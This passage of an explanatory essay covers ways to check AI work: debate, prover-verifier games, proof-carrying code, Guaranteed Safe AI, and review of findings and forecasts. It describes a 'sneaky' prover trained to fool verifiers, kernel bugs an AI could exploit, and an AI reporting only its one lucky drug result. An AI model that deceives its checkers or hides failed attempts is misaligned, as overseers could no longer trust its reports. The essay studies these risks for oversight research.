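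However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many parts a little, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts. In one of the paper's examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most four times the chance that any one study is wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its steps is more fragile, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. Mathematical proofs usually need every step, so the protocol seems better suited to weighing evidence than to checking proofs.

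Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she divides each claim into few parts. In their bound, his effort grows more than eightfold with each extra part. Their theorem concerns idealized debaters, and its first version was wrong. The paper's July 2026 version acknowledges that an earlier preprint incorrectly defined stability, the condition that an argument must survive small doubts. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

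Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs from debates in which language models were both the debaters and the judge. But an earlier study found that debate did not make human judges more accurate when their time was limited.

### Training a model to be easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at OpenAI in which one language model, the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller model, the verifier, judged the solutions. The prover played one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it earned one for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. After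 each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions.

In OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors. By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, and more of its solutions were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

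When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and the prover ended up both weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not get better at resisting false solutions. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, though they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, this method will not work when the checker is too much weaker than the AI system.

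The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people seemed to find them harder to spot. The second finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, which the researchers acknowledge, but it is what one would expect from a system rewarded for convincing mistakes. The experiment also relied on an answer key, which nobody has for a new scientific claim.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. This resembles formalizing a finished proof. The rewriting did not reduce accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work, so it is not yet clear how much the method helps people.

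### Programs that come with a proof

Outside mathematics, these methods work best for computer programs, because a program is already a formal text. Lean began as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, which comes with a formal proof that it obeys a stated rule, such as never reading another program's memory. The recipient checks the proof with a small program before running the code, and doesn't need to know who wrote it.

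AI systems can write both the code and such proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), David Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI system to trick than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. The bugs that people found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show that an AI system could still trick one. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

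A proof that a program obeys a rule covers only what the rule requires, and the rule can be too weak, just as a formal statement in mathematics can. Suppose the rule for a sorting program is that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list obeys this rule, as does one that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. To exclude both, the rule must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

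Some machines can have proofs too, if equations describe them well enough. Suppose x and y measure how far a machine is from its target, and they change at the rates −x + y and −x − y. To prove that the machine always settles down, let V = x² + y². Its rate of change is

2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²) = −2V.

So V shrinks towards zero, and x and y do too. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Checking this one takes a line of algebra, but finding one for a complicated machine can be very hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for an ARIA research programme, Ammann proposes having AI systems search for such functions and small, trusted programs check them.

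The algebra proves that the equations settle down, but the real machine may not follow them. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. They did not prove that the lander would survive, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

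### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees that cover their effects on the world. Such a guarantee needs three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically what will happen if the AI system takes a given action.
- A **safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable.
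- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the model might describe how traffic moves and the specification might forbid collisions. The verifier would then have to show that a proposed manoeuvre keeps the risk of a collision below an agreed limit.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. This is a strong objection to proving things about the model itself. But the proposal allows the verifier to check each output instead, as Lean checks a proof without examining the AI system that wrote it.

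His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even a small ε adds up over many steps, which is also why long proofs look unreliable. But a kernel can check every step of a proof, which it can't do for the accuracy of a world model.

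Biology is an extreme case. Dickson considers what it would take to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless to people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on his post says the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain known pathogens. Such a question is much easier to specify, but it leaves out pathogens nobody has listed.

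*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model does not have to be exact. It can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, rather than the exact temperature. Its predictions just need to be broad enough to include whatever really happens. Sensors can also check events against the model and switch control to a simpler backup system when they don't match. This is a good answer for a machine that has a wide safety margin and a safe way to stop, but it's less helpful for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice. A model broad enough to cover everything people might do with the advice would probably rule out most of it.

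Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so such models must be possible. But the system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee must cover every action the verifier approves. The system's model may also be in a form nobody can inspect.

Human values are also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. The top level of their scale for specifications encodes everything people might want in every situation, and nobody knows how to write such a specification. They suggest narrower substitutes for particular uses, and want society to decide how much risk to accept. A verifier can enforce that decision but can't be used to check whether it was a good one.

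ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiers of this kind. In May 2026 its director, Nora Ammann, wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann expects people will mainly need to audit the specifications and assumptions as AI systems do more of the proving. Buzzard also tells readers of a Lean proof to start with these.

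### Findings and forecasts

Many important claims have no formal statement that a proof checker could verify. For example, an AI system might report that a drug slows a disease, or forecast that a higher minimum wage will cut teenage employment by 2% within three years. Some of the habits from mathematics still help in evaluating such claims.

A reviewer can split the drug claim into separate questions: whether the trial took place as described, whether the patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether the reported figures follow from the data, and whether the result would hold for other patients. A reviewer with the data can check the figures in an afternoon, but that doesn't answer the other questions. Splitting a claim also helps less here than in mathematics, where proving all five lemmas that a theorem follows from proves the theorem. If a finding depends on five independent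 claims that are each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

Replication helps if it is independent. Running the same analysis again can reveal a mistake in the calculation, but finding a fault in the data requires collecting new data. Agreement between several AI models is weaker evidence if they learned from the same papers, just as two proof checkers give less protection if they share a bug.

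It also helps to make the claimant spell out a disputed step, as mathematicians have asked Mochizuki to do in the abc dispute. In an argument over the minimum wage, the disputed step might be how many employers would replace staff with machines, which economists can study. Or it might be whether higher pay for most workers is worth fewer jobs for some. Identifying that disagreement is useful, but more evidence will not settle it.

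The rule that we can ignore how the claimant got a result fails outside mathematics. Failed attempts do not weaken a formal proof, but they can weaken statistical evidence. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. An AI system that tests 20 useless drugs by this standard has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. If it reports only that drug, a reviewer can check every calculation and find no mistake. The reviewer therefore also needs a record of everything else the system tried, and reason to believe that the record is complete and the data are genuine.

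Forecasts also can't be checked as quickly as formal proofs. An AI system can write a three-year forecast in a minute, but nobody can check it for three years, and by then the government has already acted. Even then, we see employment only with the higher wage and have to estimate what it would have been without it. We can ask the system to name the measure, the date and a probability in advance, then check over hundreds of forecasts whether, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But this means relying on the system's record, which we don't need to do with a formal proof, and a good record on next month's events is weak evidence about a forecast for 2040.
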